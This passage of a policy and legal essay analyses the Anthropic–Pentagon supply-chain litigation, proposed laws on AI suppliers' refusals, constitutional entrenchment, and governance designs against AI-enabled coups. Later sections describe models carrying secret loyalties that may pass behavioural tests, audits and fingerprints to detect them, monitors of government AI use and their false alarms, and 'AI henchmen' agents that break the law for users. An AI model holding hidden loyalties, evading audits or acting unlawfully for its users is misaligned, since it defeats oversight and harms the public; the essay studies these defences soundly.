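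Anthropic answered several of these points with evidence the government did not dispute. The company cannot alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users ask it. The government then stopped claiming that the company could interfere during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the disputed operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department that he did not object to Claude's use in it.

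The Pentagon's underlying worry doesn't depend on bad faith, however. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the department, argues that judges should give more weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). A commander who relies on software needs to know beforehand what it will refuse to do.

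### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results from largely the same record.

| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defense procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
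| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | Unlawful | Harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had wanted to make an example of a critic. Hegseth denounced Anthropic's "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin still left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

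The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology in wartime. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive is irrelevant, though he accepted that its intentions were noble, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also held that the order had nothing to do with Anthropic's public advocacy,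 according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act required malicious intent, as the older statute does. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. Lin had treated the same episode as a question from one executive, which Amodei later settled. The majority's version makes the Pentagon's fear look much more reasonable.

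Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with no decision announced, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

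### What a refusal can cost

For now, an AI company that refuses a government demand risks losing all its defense business. The Pentagon could always have stopped buying directly from Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets it bar other contractors from using Claude in their defense work. Anthropic estimated that all the measures, including those Lin has blocked, would cut its revenue from defense customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic had grown quickly in the meantime, but Lin's injunction had protected the company for most of that period.

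Constitutional law gives only limited help to a company that refuses a government use of its AI. The First Amendment protected Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon, and Hegseth's posts supplied much of the evidence that he was punishing Anthropic for it. A more careful administration could avoid mentioning a company's opinions and cite only the contract term the company rejected.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to a model trained to refuse illegal orders. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might not perform functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary", according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A hostile executive would presumably deem its own orders authorized. The case concerned uses the Pentagon described as lawful, so a court might treat a plainly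 illegal order differently, but a supplier would have to risk its contracts to find out.

The judges' concern about unpredictable AI is even broader. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models. If opacity and distrust are enough to justify excluding a supplier, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company it falls out with.

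### Requiring a written certification

Congress could adapt the wiretap certification to AI. Before a supplier provided a model for a listed use, such as bulk analysis of Americans' messages, a named official would have to state in writing which law allowed the use and why no warrant was necessary. The certification would protect the supplier from lawsuits, and a supplier that provided the model without one would owe minimum damages to the people affected. Companies might well support this, because it would protect them as well as restrict them.

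Certification addresses the objection that companies are poor judges of legality, because the official makes the legal claim and the supplier checks only that the document exists. It can also work for classified projects, since the supplier's cleared staff could read a secret certification and the congressional intelligence committees could receive a copy. But a supplier that cannot see the military's prompts would not know whether officials were staying within the certification, so the agency would still need logs that an outsider could inspect. In an emergency, officials could start immediately and complete the certification within days. The wiretapping law gives them seven days to seek a judge's approval for emergency surveillance.

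The main weakness is that the official who signs works for the president. Justice Department officials refused to sign in 2004, but a hostile executive would choose people who would sign. A false certification would at least leave a record of who was responsible, which a later administration or court could use.

The statute could also let a company challenge a certification before a judge. Section 702 gives phone and internet companies this right when they receive a surveillance directive. Yahoo used a similar right under an earlier law and lost in 2008, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Few companies will take that risk, so the statute should suspend penalties until the judge rules.

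### Protecting a supplier that refuses

Managers may not punish federal employees for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. Congress could give similar protection to suppliers that refuse a use they reasonably believe is unlawful, by barring agencies from treating the refusal as a breach of contract or a reason for exclusion. Because a court would decide afterwards whether the belief was reasonable, suppliers would still have to judge legality at their own risk and would probably refuse only in clear cases.

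But this protection would not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses. The company argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do. Congress could close that gap by forbidding the uses themselves, as the bills modelled on Anthropic's limits would partly do. It could also protect developers that refuse certain lawful uses. A 1973 law sponsored by Frank Church offers a precedent. It barred officials from using a hospital's receipt of certain federal funds as grounds for requiring it to perform abortions despite its moral objections.

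A ban on retaliation would be narrower. Congress could amend both supply chain statutes so that a limit the supplier has openly disclosed does not count as sabotage or manipulation. The Pentagon could still buy elsewhere, or specify that a particular weapon must not depend on the supplier's model. These options would meet its legitimate need for predictable software without letting it cut a company off from other customers.

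The ban should depend on how far a penalty reaches rather than on the official's motive, since two courts disagreed about motive on much the same evidence. The statute could require advance notice and a risk assessment by someone outside the negotiations for any penalty that extends beyond the disputed contract. Pentagon rules already assign the assessment under the 2010 law to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. The D.C. Circuit excused similar failures under the 2018 act as harmless, so the statute should say that a designation is void if officials skip these steps.

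The ban has potential allies in business. Four technology trade associations, including TechNet, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic. Former military service secretaries and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also filed supporting briefs.

But none of these protections can stop a rival from complying, and a president planning to misuse AI needs only one capable supplier that agrees. Until recently Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Its refusal therefore had some force, but the Pentagon has since found other suppliers.

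### Making refusal compulsory

A duty to refuse would bind every supplier, as the wiretap law does, so a company that refused would not lose business to a less scrupulous competitor. The duty could cover a short list of uses, such as selecting people for surveillance because of their lawful political activity. The people harmed could sue a company that complied with an unlawful request.

A developer cannot refuse a request it never sees. Anthropic's two limits were only contract terms, and it had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but the company cannot read the scores. The duty would therefore have to apply before delivery. The law could require developers to train their models to refuse the listed uses, as proposals for law-following AI suggest, and to let an independent tester check the result.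 Congress would also have to amend the 2018 act. Otherwise, the Pentagon could treat a model that complied with the duty as a supply chain risk.

Training a model to refuse also produces mistakes, as the CDC found. A short, specific list of uses to refuse should cause fewer mistakes than a general instruction to obey the law, which would require the model to resolve questions on which judges disagree. A duty on developers would not stop an agency from downloading a free open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify without the developer's help, so the statute would also have to bind the contractors who install such models and the agencies that use them.

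A president might also try to override the duty with emergency powers. When Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the act let the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work and protected complying companies from lawsuits. Its regulations allowed a company to reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic might have argued that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude, but the Pentagon never carried out the threat, so no court had to rule on that argument.

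Congress could settle the question by stating that the duty to refuse prevails over the Defense Production Act. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress. Such a statute would therefore give a supplier a strong case, although the D.C. Circuit's caution in April suggests that judges may be slow to intervene during a war.

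### Whether companies should have a veto

Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This objection has little force against a statutory duty, because elected legislators would choose the forbidden uses and could change them.

This objection is much stronger against a broad right to refuse. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Whether or not he was right, one businessman affected the course of a military operation. A company leader plotting to seize power could also withdraw AI from a lawful government during a crisis.

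The law should therefore protect only refusals based on limits that the supplier wrote into the contract in advance, on grounds that Congress has listed. Anthropic presumably meant its offer to consider exceptions by phone as a concession, but the Pentagon's complaint about it was reasonable, because a commander can plan around a fixed limit more easily than around an executive's answer on the day.

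## Constitutional entrenchment, supermajority rules and militant democracy

If Congress protected AI suppliers that refuse unlawful requests, a later Congress and president could repeal the protection. Entrenching a rule makes it harder to change than an ordinary law, so that a government with a bare majority cannot remove it. Germany has used entrenchment to protect its highest court from a future hostile government, but Hungary's former governing party also used it to protect itself.

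### How hard it is to change an entrenched rule

| Form | What a change requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | A majority of each chamber and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber over a veto | US Privacy Act |
| Supermajority statute | More than a simple majority, often two thirds | Hungary's "cardinal" laws |
| Constitutional clause | A special procedure, sometimes with a referendum or the states' approval | Most of the US, German and South Korean constitutions |
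| Unamendable clause | A new constitution | Human dignity and democracy in Germany |

How a supermajority rule counts votes can matter as much as the fraction it requires. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The constitution required the votes of two thirds of the members present. The Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, so they could not vote against the act and did not count towards the total. Where a rule counts only members present, a government can reduce the number of votes it needs by detaining opponents, and software that locates people from phone and camera data would make that easier.

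A US constitutional amendment normally starts in Congress, where two thirds of the members voting in each chamber must propose it. A veto override has the same threshold, so from January 2027 Democrats would need the same 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The president has no formal role. Three quarters of the states, or 38 of 50, must then ratify the amendment. Two thirds of the states can also ask Congress to call a convention to propose amendments, but this has never happened.

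Thirteen states can therefore block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5 percent of the population. Republicans controlled the legislatures of more than half the states going into the 2026 elections, so an AI amendment that looked like a rebuke to Trump would have no chance. One that exempted him might do better. After Franklin Roosevelt won four elections, Congress proposed the two-term limit in 1947 and exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman. The states took nearly four years to ratify it.

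A Congress with enough votes to propose an AI amendment could enact the same limit immediately as a statute, even over a veto. The amendment would be worth the extra work because, unlike a statute, it would bind later Congresses and could override the Supreme Court, for example by protecting an AI auditor from dismissal by the president.

### Why one Congress cannot bind the next

Congress cannot protect an AI law from ordinary repeal by requiring a two-thirds vote of each chamber to repeal it. The Supreme Court treats it as an axiom that, in the words of Posner and Vermeule's *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". The law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), give the main argument for this rule. A statute that stopped later legislatures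 from acting would work like a constitutional restraint, and the Constitution allows new restraints only through the amendment procedure.

Posner and Vermeule want courts to discard the rule that one legislature cannot bind its successors. They argue that the Constitution's text does not contain it, and that legislatures already constrain their successors in practice, for example by borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay. But without the rule, a president's party could lock in broad surveillance powers during its last weeks in control as easily as reformers could lock in limits. For laws on government AI, the rule probably does more good than harm.

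Congress could also use weaker devices. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) notes that even opponents of entrenchment do not claim that every procedural obstacle breaks the rule against it. These obstacles include required hearings, limits on when members can consider a bill, and supermajority votes to advance it. The Senate could, for example, require 60 votes to consider any bill that loosened the AI limit, although a simple majority of senators could abandon that requirement. Congress could also state that no later law authorizes AI surveillance of lawful protesters unless it says so expressly, much as it did in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 for exemptions from that act. A later Congress could still override the limit, but a hostile executive would find it harder to claim that a vague line in a defense bill had done so.

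Politicians can also make a policy last without any special voting rule. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs 2015) describes how politicians adopt policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, or move decisions to courts and agencies. Courts condemn formal entrenchment but mostly ignore or excuse these methods. New York's protections for public employees lasted partly because unions defended them, and a federal limit could gain defenders the same way. If AI suppliers were immune from lawsuits whenever they held a proper written certification, they would lobby against repealing the certification rule. But a company that earned billions from a surveillance system would also fight to keep it.

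### Militant democracy in Germany

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict people who use its freedoms to abolish it. Karl Loewenstein, a German legal scholar who had emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power, named it. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he argued that fascism was a technique for gaining power that used elections, free speech and parliamentary seats as cover. He thought Germany's first democracy had defended itself too weakly. Bavaria openly defied a 1922 law to protect the republic, and hostile judges weakened it. After the 1930 elections, a constitutional amendment against the extremists could not pass without their votes.

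Loewenstein conceded that Germany's ban on socialism from 1878 to 1890 had not stopped the Social Democrats from recovering, but he argued that ideas survive suppression while a mere technique does not. This is a weak answer, because governments that want to ban their opponents rarely admit that those opponents have ideas. He also accepted that democracies might have to suspend rights and concentrate power in the government to stop outsiders from taking over the state. Those measures would make matters worse if the threat came from a leader who already ran the government and its AI systems.

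Under the Basic Law, the constitution West Germany adopted in 1949, only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party or declare that someone has forfeited a right by abusing it to fight democracy. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban another far-right party, which it considered too weak to achieve its aims. It has never declared a forfeiture of rights. Article 79(3) forbids amendments affecting the country's federal structure or the basic principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, so even a unanimous parliament could not lawfully abolish elections.

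But the court that enforces these limits depended for decades on an ordinary statute. In 2019 the journalist Maximilian Steinbeis imagined a chancellor who used a simple majority to add a third panel to the court, filled it with allies and gave it every case against the government. A governing party in Poland had undermined the courts by formally legal means, which made the scenario plausible. The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) was also rising in the polls.

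On 19 December 2024, two months before an early election, the Bundestag voted 600 to 69 to move the main rules on the Federal Constitutional Court into the Basic Law. The upper house, the Bundesrat, agreed the next day. According to Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, these rules include the number of panels and judges, a single 12-year term, and the binding force of the court's decisions. The timing mattered because, in the parliament elected in February 2025, the parties that had drafted the amendment held 413 of 630 seats, seven short of the two thirds needed to amend the Basic Law.

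The amendment left out the rule that judges must be elected by a two-thirds vote, so a simple majority can still change it. The drafters feared that if the rule were entrenched, an extremist party with a third of the seats could block every appointment and the majority could not remove the rule. They added a fallback in ordinary law that lets the other chamber fill a seat after a long deadlock. Böckenförde (2024) criticised such omissions in *Resilience lite* while the plan was still under discussion, and warned that law can slow a majority determined to dismantle democratic institutions but cannot stop it indefinitely.

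The amendment is the best available model for entrenching limits on AI early. The government and the main opposition party agreed to it when neither expected to benefit from a captured court, and they gave up very little because it mostly wrote existing practice into the constitution.

### South Korea, December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, and he accused it of working against the state. A military decree banned political activity, including that of the Assembly. Soldiers landed by helicopter at the parliament building while police blocked its gates.

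Article 77 of South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. At about 1 a.m., after legislators had climbed fences to get in and their staff had barricaded doors with furniture, all 190 members present voted to end it. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's party. Yoon announced at about 4:30 a.m. that he would lift martial law.

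The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out of the chamber and that he had not done so. A colonel in the capital's defense command testified that he had received a similar order and told reinforcements not to cross a bridge to the Assembly. Crowds of citizens also obstructed the troops.

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed, after most of his party boycotted a first attempt a week earlier. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. The court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to lift martial law partly to the citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

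The constitution provided a clear rule, a body with authority to apply it, and a lawful way to remove the president afterwards. It also gave officers who were unsure of their orders a definite moment after which continuing was plainly illegal. But it still depended on people getting 151 legislators into the chamber and on others choosing not to stop them.

If automated units had followed Yoon's orders and sealed the building within half an hour, or removed members as they arrived, they would have prevented the vote, and martial law would have remained formally valid. The courts would have remained too, but they also needed people to carry out their decisions. In January 2025 Yoon's guards blocked investigators who came to arrest him. When the investigators returned twelve days later, most of the guards stood aside. Yoon could not have relied on persuading every guard, but a developer could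 have programmed an automated guard force to hold the gate.

Woo Won-shik, then speaker of South Korea's National Assembly, whom troops had reportedly planned to detain, identified the flaw in Article 77 of the constitution. The Assembly can lift martial law, but a president doesn't need its approval to impose it, and so can keep it in force by preventing a vote. Woo said this led to the idea of besieging the Assembly and arresting him (Lee, 2026, *Assembly speaker vows to reform 'outdated' Constitution with local election referendum*). Six parties proposed an amendment under which martial law would lapse unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours, so blocking the vote would end martial law.

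Yoon's former party prevented a vote on the amendment in May 2026. The amendment needed the votes of 191 of 286 members (The Straits Times, *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*). In September, President Lee Jae Myung said he would not seek a second term, and his party set up a task force on constitutional change (Son, 2026, *Ruling party revives push to revise constitution*). In November, the new speaker ruled out a second term for Lee (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*). Separating the reform from the incumbent's own interests was probably necessary to win opposition votes, much as exempting Truman had made it easier to limit later presidents.

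Even with the amendment, 48 hours would be a long time against automated forces, since the 2024 crisis lasted six hours. Military systems would also have to enforce the deadline. Engineers could build them so that their permission to operate inside the country expires unless the legislature renews it with a code that the president does not hold. A plotter who ignored the law would then also have to defeat the systems' security to keep using them.

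### Hungary's supermajority laws

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two thirds of Hungary's parliamentary seats in 2010 with about 53 percent of the vote. It wrote a new constitution without the opposition's support and placed many subjects under cardinal laws, which can be changed only by a two-thirds vote of the members present. iDNES.cz's *Volby v Maďarsku 2026* (2026) lists courts, elections, the police, military deployments and emergencies among those subjects. A legal limit on AI would cover these areas. Fidesz also put loyalists in key offices, so a successor with an ordinary majority would have governed under Fidesz's rules and alongside its appointees.

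Hungarian voters gave Péter Magyar's party a two-thirds majority in April 2026, and the new government used it against Fidesz. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which bars Orbán from returning, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). Another amendment passed in July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent. It created a way to remove the president, whom the Fidesz majority had elected, if he refuses to sign constitutional changes, and it set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges (New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026)).

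Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), written while the July amendment was still a draft, accepted that the government had a mandate to undo Fidesz's capture of institutions. But it objected that the public had only five days to comment, and compared the retirement rule to one Fidesz had used in 2011 to force out senior judges. Magyar's supporters can reply that waiting would have left Fidesz's appointees able to obstruct the repairs. Both points are reasonable. Entrenchment causes the difficulty, because a government that cannot fix a captured state by ordinary means will use extraordinary ones.

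Hungary's two-thirds threshold for constitutional amendments failed to protect the opposition because its election system can turn half of the votes into two thirds of the seats. No US party has come close in recent decades to controlling two thirds of both chambers of Congress and 38 states. This makes the US Constitution very hard to amend, whether a hostile president wants to rewrite it or others want to improve it.

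Party bans carry a similar risk. South Korea's Constitutional Court dissolved a small left-wing party in 2014 at the government's request. Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the Move Forward party in 2024, a year after it won more seats than any other party. Six of the eleven judges on Turkey's Constitutional Court voted to close the governing party in 2008, one short of the number required. With AI, a government could search millions of posts and messages by an opposition party's members and use the hundred most damaging ones to argue for a ban. Judges would also need to see the posts and messages that the search left out.

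### Whether entrenched clauses deter anyone

The best evidence comes from presidential term limits, because outsiders can easily see when a president breaks one. The law professor Mila Versteeg and colleagues found that, since 2000, about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their final term tried to stay, and roughly a third of those attempts failed. Hardly any of them simply ignored the constitution. Most tried to amend it or found judges willing to reinterpret it, and popular resistance stopped more of them than courts did.

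These figures suggest that the constitutional text influences how leaders try to stay in office, but they cannot show how many leaders it deterred, because presidents who stepped down might have done so anyway. Countries that entrench limits may also be the ones whose politicians already respect them. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) examines how constitutional arrangements become entrenched against people with the power to change them. The text cannot be the whole explanation, since identical wording is effective in only some countries.

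Unamendable clauses have failed in different ways. Honduras's constitution made its ban on presidential re-election unamendable, but in 2015 the Supreme Court declared the ban inapplicable, and the sitting president won another term. In Niger, President Mamadou Tandja faced a similar clause in 2009. He dissolved the parliament and the Constitutional Court, held a referendum to stay in office, and lost power to a military coup the following year. The clause did not deter Tandja, but it forced him to break the law openly. That helps only if the people or AI systems carrying out a leader's orders might refuse illegal ones.

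Entrenchment also does little against a leader who does not need to change the protected text. Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, warn that older techniques may not work when democracies die "by a thousand cuts". Selective tax audits, for example, would not change any constitutional clause.

### What an AI clause could say

A clause requiring human command of force might ban the use of weapons against people inside the country except on the order of an officer answerable to the courts. One officer loyal to the person seizing power could satisfy it, which is also the weakness of the human-judgment rule in the Senate's defense draft. The constitution could instead forbid any one person to control more than a set share of the country's automated forces, but a fixed share would soon be out of date, and courts would struggle to measure it. It would be safer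 for the constitution to require divided command and for Congress to set the numbers by statute.

A clause requiring legislative consent is easier to write because a court can tell whether a vote took place. Article 87a of Germany's Basic Law is one model. In the English text on Legislationline, it lets the government use the armed forces against organised armed insurgents when the police are insufficient, but the government must stop if either chamber of parliament demands it. In the United States, the Insurrection Act lets a president send troops into cities without asking Congress. The Supreme Court struck down one-chamber vetoes in *Chadha*, so giving either chamber the power to stop a deployment immediately would take a constitutional amendment. If the amendment also included the automatic lapse proposed in South Korea, any deployment that Congress had not approved would end even if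 neither chamber voted to stop it.

The clause should define automated forces by what they do, such as detaining people or blocking access to a building, so that it also covers machines invented later. A narrow definition would be hard to fix because 38 states would have to ratify any change. The clause should also let any member of Congress sue, because judges might otherwise rule that nobody has standing.

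Congress is not close to voting on any constitutional amendment about AI. The closest constitutional provisions already in force protect data. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and two years later its Supreme Court relied on that clause when it ordered a company to delete a former senator's brain data. Since 2014, voters in Missouri, Michigan and Montana have amended their state constitutions to protect electronic data, each by a margin of about three to one or more. Police in those states generally need a warrant to search such data, and legislators cannot remove the protection without another statewide vote.

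State constitutions are the most realistic place to entrench limits on government AI, although they cannot bind federal agencies. They could bar police and the National Guard under a governor's command from using automated force without the legislature's consent. In more than a dozen states, citizens can put an amendment on the ballot by petition, without the agreement of the officials whose power it would limit.

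## Bills and legal designs proposed by AI governance researchers

A constitutional limit on federal AI is unlikely for now, so researchers who study AI-enabled coups have mostly designed rules for ordinary statutes, procurement contracts and the companies that train the models. The most detailed designs come from Forethought and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Most describe what a law should achieve but don't include legislative text. The bills on military AI already before Congress are fully drafted but have narrower aims.

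### Logs, alarms and shared command

Forethought wants Congress to require agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and to designate those logs as federal records. Suppliers often cannot keep the logs themselves because their government contracts forbid them to retain any data. Under the Federal Records Act, agencies would need the national archivist's approval to destroy the logs. The public could also request them, though agencies could withhold classified ones.

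However, the executive controls enforcement of that act. Only the attorney general can sue to recover records that an agency has unlawfully removed, and Trump dismissed the archivist in February 2025. The act also does not cover the president's closest advisers, whose records fall under a separate law that gives the president control over them until he leaves office. If a White House aide queried a model directly, the log might never become a federal record. Automatically sending a copy to the GAO would protect the evidence better than the designation would.

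Forethought also proposes automatic notice, in which software would flag suspicious AI activity to something like the FISA court or a congressional committee. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask whether agencies' AI could go further and send committees real-time updates or comply with subpoenas by itself. This kind of monitoring would require a lot of information because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, some work towards a coup looks like lobbying or routine security testing, and the pattern may emerge only over many sessions. They want reviewers to see each user's role and duties as well as the requests.

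False alarms would be a problem. If agencies sent AI systems ten million requests a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce a thousand false alarms a day, far more than a committee's cleared staff could investigate. A statute could reduce the number by listing the events that trigger a notice, such as a search for a judge or a member of Congress, but the monitor would then miss abuses not on the list.

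For military AI, Davidson and colleagues suggest that orders either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto the orders. Forethought adds a limit on how much autonomous force any one person can command, and geofencing to stop machines from operating in forbidden areas. Neither proposes a number for the limit.

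A limit on its own is easy to evade. If no officer may command more than a fifth of the army's drones, a president with five loyal officers can still control all of them. The approvals therefore matter more, and at least one approver should be someone the president cannot dismiss. A judge is the safest choice because the Supreme Court does not let members of Congress, or officers Congress can remove, execute the laws.

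### Audits and a government AI project

Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company built its model, because a model with a secret loyalty may have learned to pass every behavioural test. The auditors would have access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history, since inserting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces in them. If a company refuses to give outsiders this much access, its own staff could do the full audit while outsiders did a more limited one.

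The same researchers also want to make secret loyalties harder to insert. Different teams would handle different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. After training, the company would compute a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and store it in several safe places. Finally, a team would try to insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions. Congress could make these measures a condition of military contracts. A fingerprint shows only that a model has not changed since the audit, so it would not reveal a secret loyalty that the audit missed.

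Audits would be much less reliable if the United States merged its leading AI companies into one national project, as some people have urged. Davidson and colleagues accept that a merger might reduce reckless competition and improve security against foreign spies. But no outside group would then understand the technology well enough to audit it, and the armed forces would depend on one supplier. They advise against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

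If a government does centralise AI development, they recommend a public-private partnership over nationalisation, with several companies selling access to the resulting models. Courts, legislative committees and ideally allied governments would oversee it. Forethought expects a government to design such a project during a crisis, when officials adopt whatever plan already exists, so it wants someone to write a good plan now. The plan would include a board representing several interests, mandatory outside audits, guaranteed access for more than one company, and an expiry date for the project's powers.

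The board would be hard to protect because, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss members of a federal board that exercised executive power. Companies and allied governments would be harder to remove, especially if the project needed their chips, staff or data.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, be loyal to their users only within the law. They contrast law-following AI with "AI henchmen", agents that break the law for their users whenever they expect to get away with it. The proposal extends an old principle of agency law, described in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), that people who act for others must still obey the law.

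The article would place legal duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights. In one of its examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system in the warden's job did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the law covers only a "person". In states that are immune from such suits, he would have nobody to sue, because the medical staff acted in good faith. The law therefore has to prevent the act beforehand.

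The duty would cover the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, the law of civil wrongs. O'Keefe and his co-authors would not require agents to follow every minor rule, and they would sometimes let an agent act in ways that might be illegal, because perfect obedience is difficult when the law is unclear and some disobedience helps legal systems develop.

They consider two ways for an agent to decide what is legal. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then act on eccentric conclusions. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. US federal judges already make similar predictions about how a state's highest court would interpret state law.

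An AI agent's predictions about the law would be least reliable for the rules that matter most in preventing a seizure of power. Many legal limits on the executive almost never reach a court, often because nobody has standing to sue, so the agent would have few rulings to base its predictions on. Existing laws may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some acts are harmless when people do them but damaging at an AI system's speed and scale, and that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent.

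Reading the law is becoming less of an obstacle for AI models. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025. Measuring whether an agent follows the law is harder, because test questions can leak into training data and judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions. Someone would also have to decide whether the agent should interpret laws by their wording or by their purpose.

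O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest in government, where officials' immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent. Under their proposal, an agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before an agency could use it in a sensitive role. Courts could also set aside regulatory directives issued by "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for the people they serve, and Congress could create a right to sue the federal government over harm these agents cause. They are less sure what to require of private companies.

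The closest the article comes to statutory language is a set of four sample duties, one each for people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. The duty on users would apply to anyone who "knowingly uses an AI agent that is not law following" and make them liable. A law meant to cover the federal government would have to name agencies expressly, because the Supreme Court normally presumes that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, as it did in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019).

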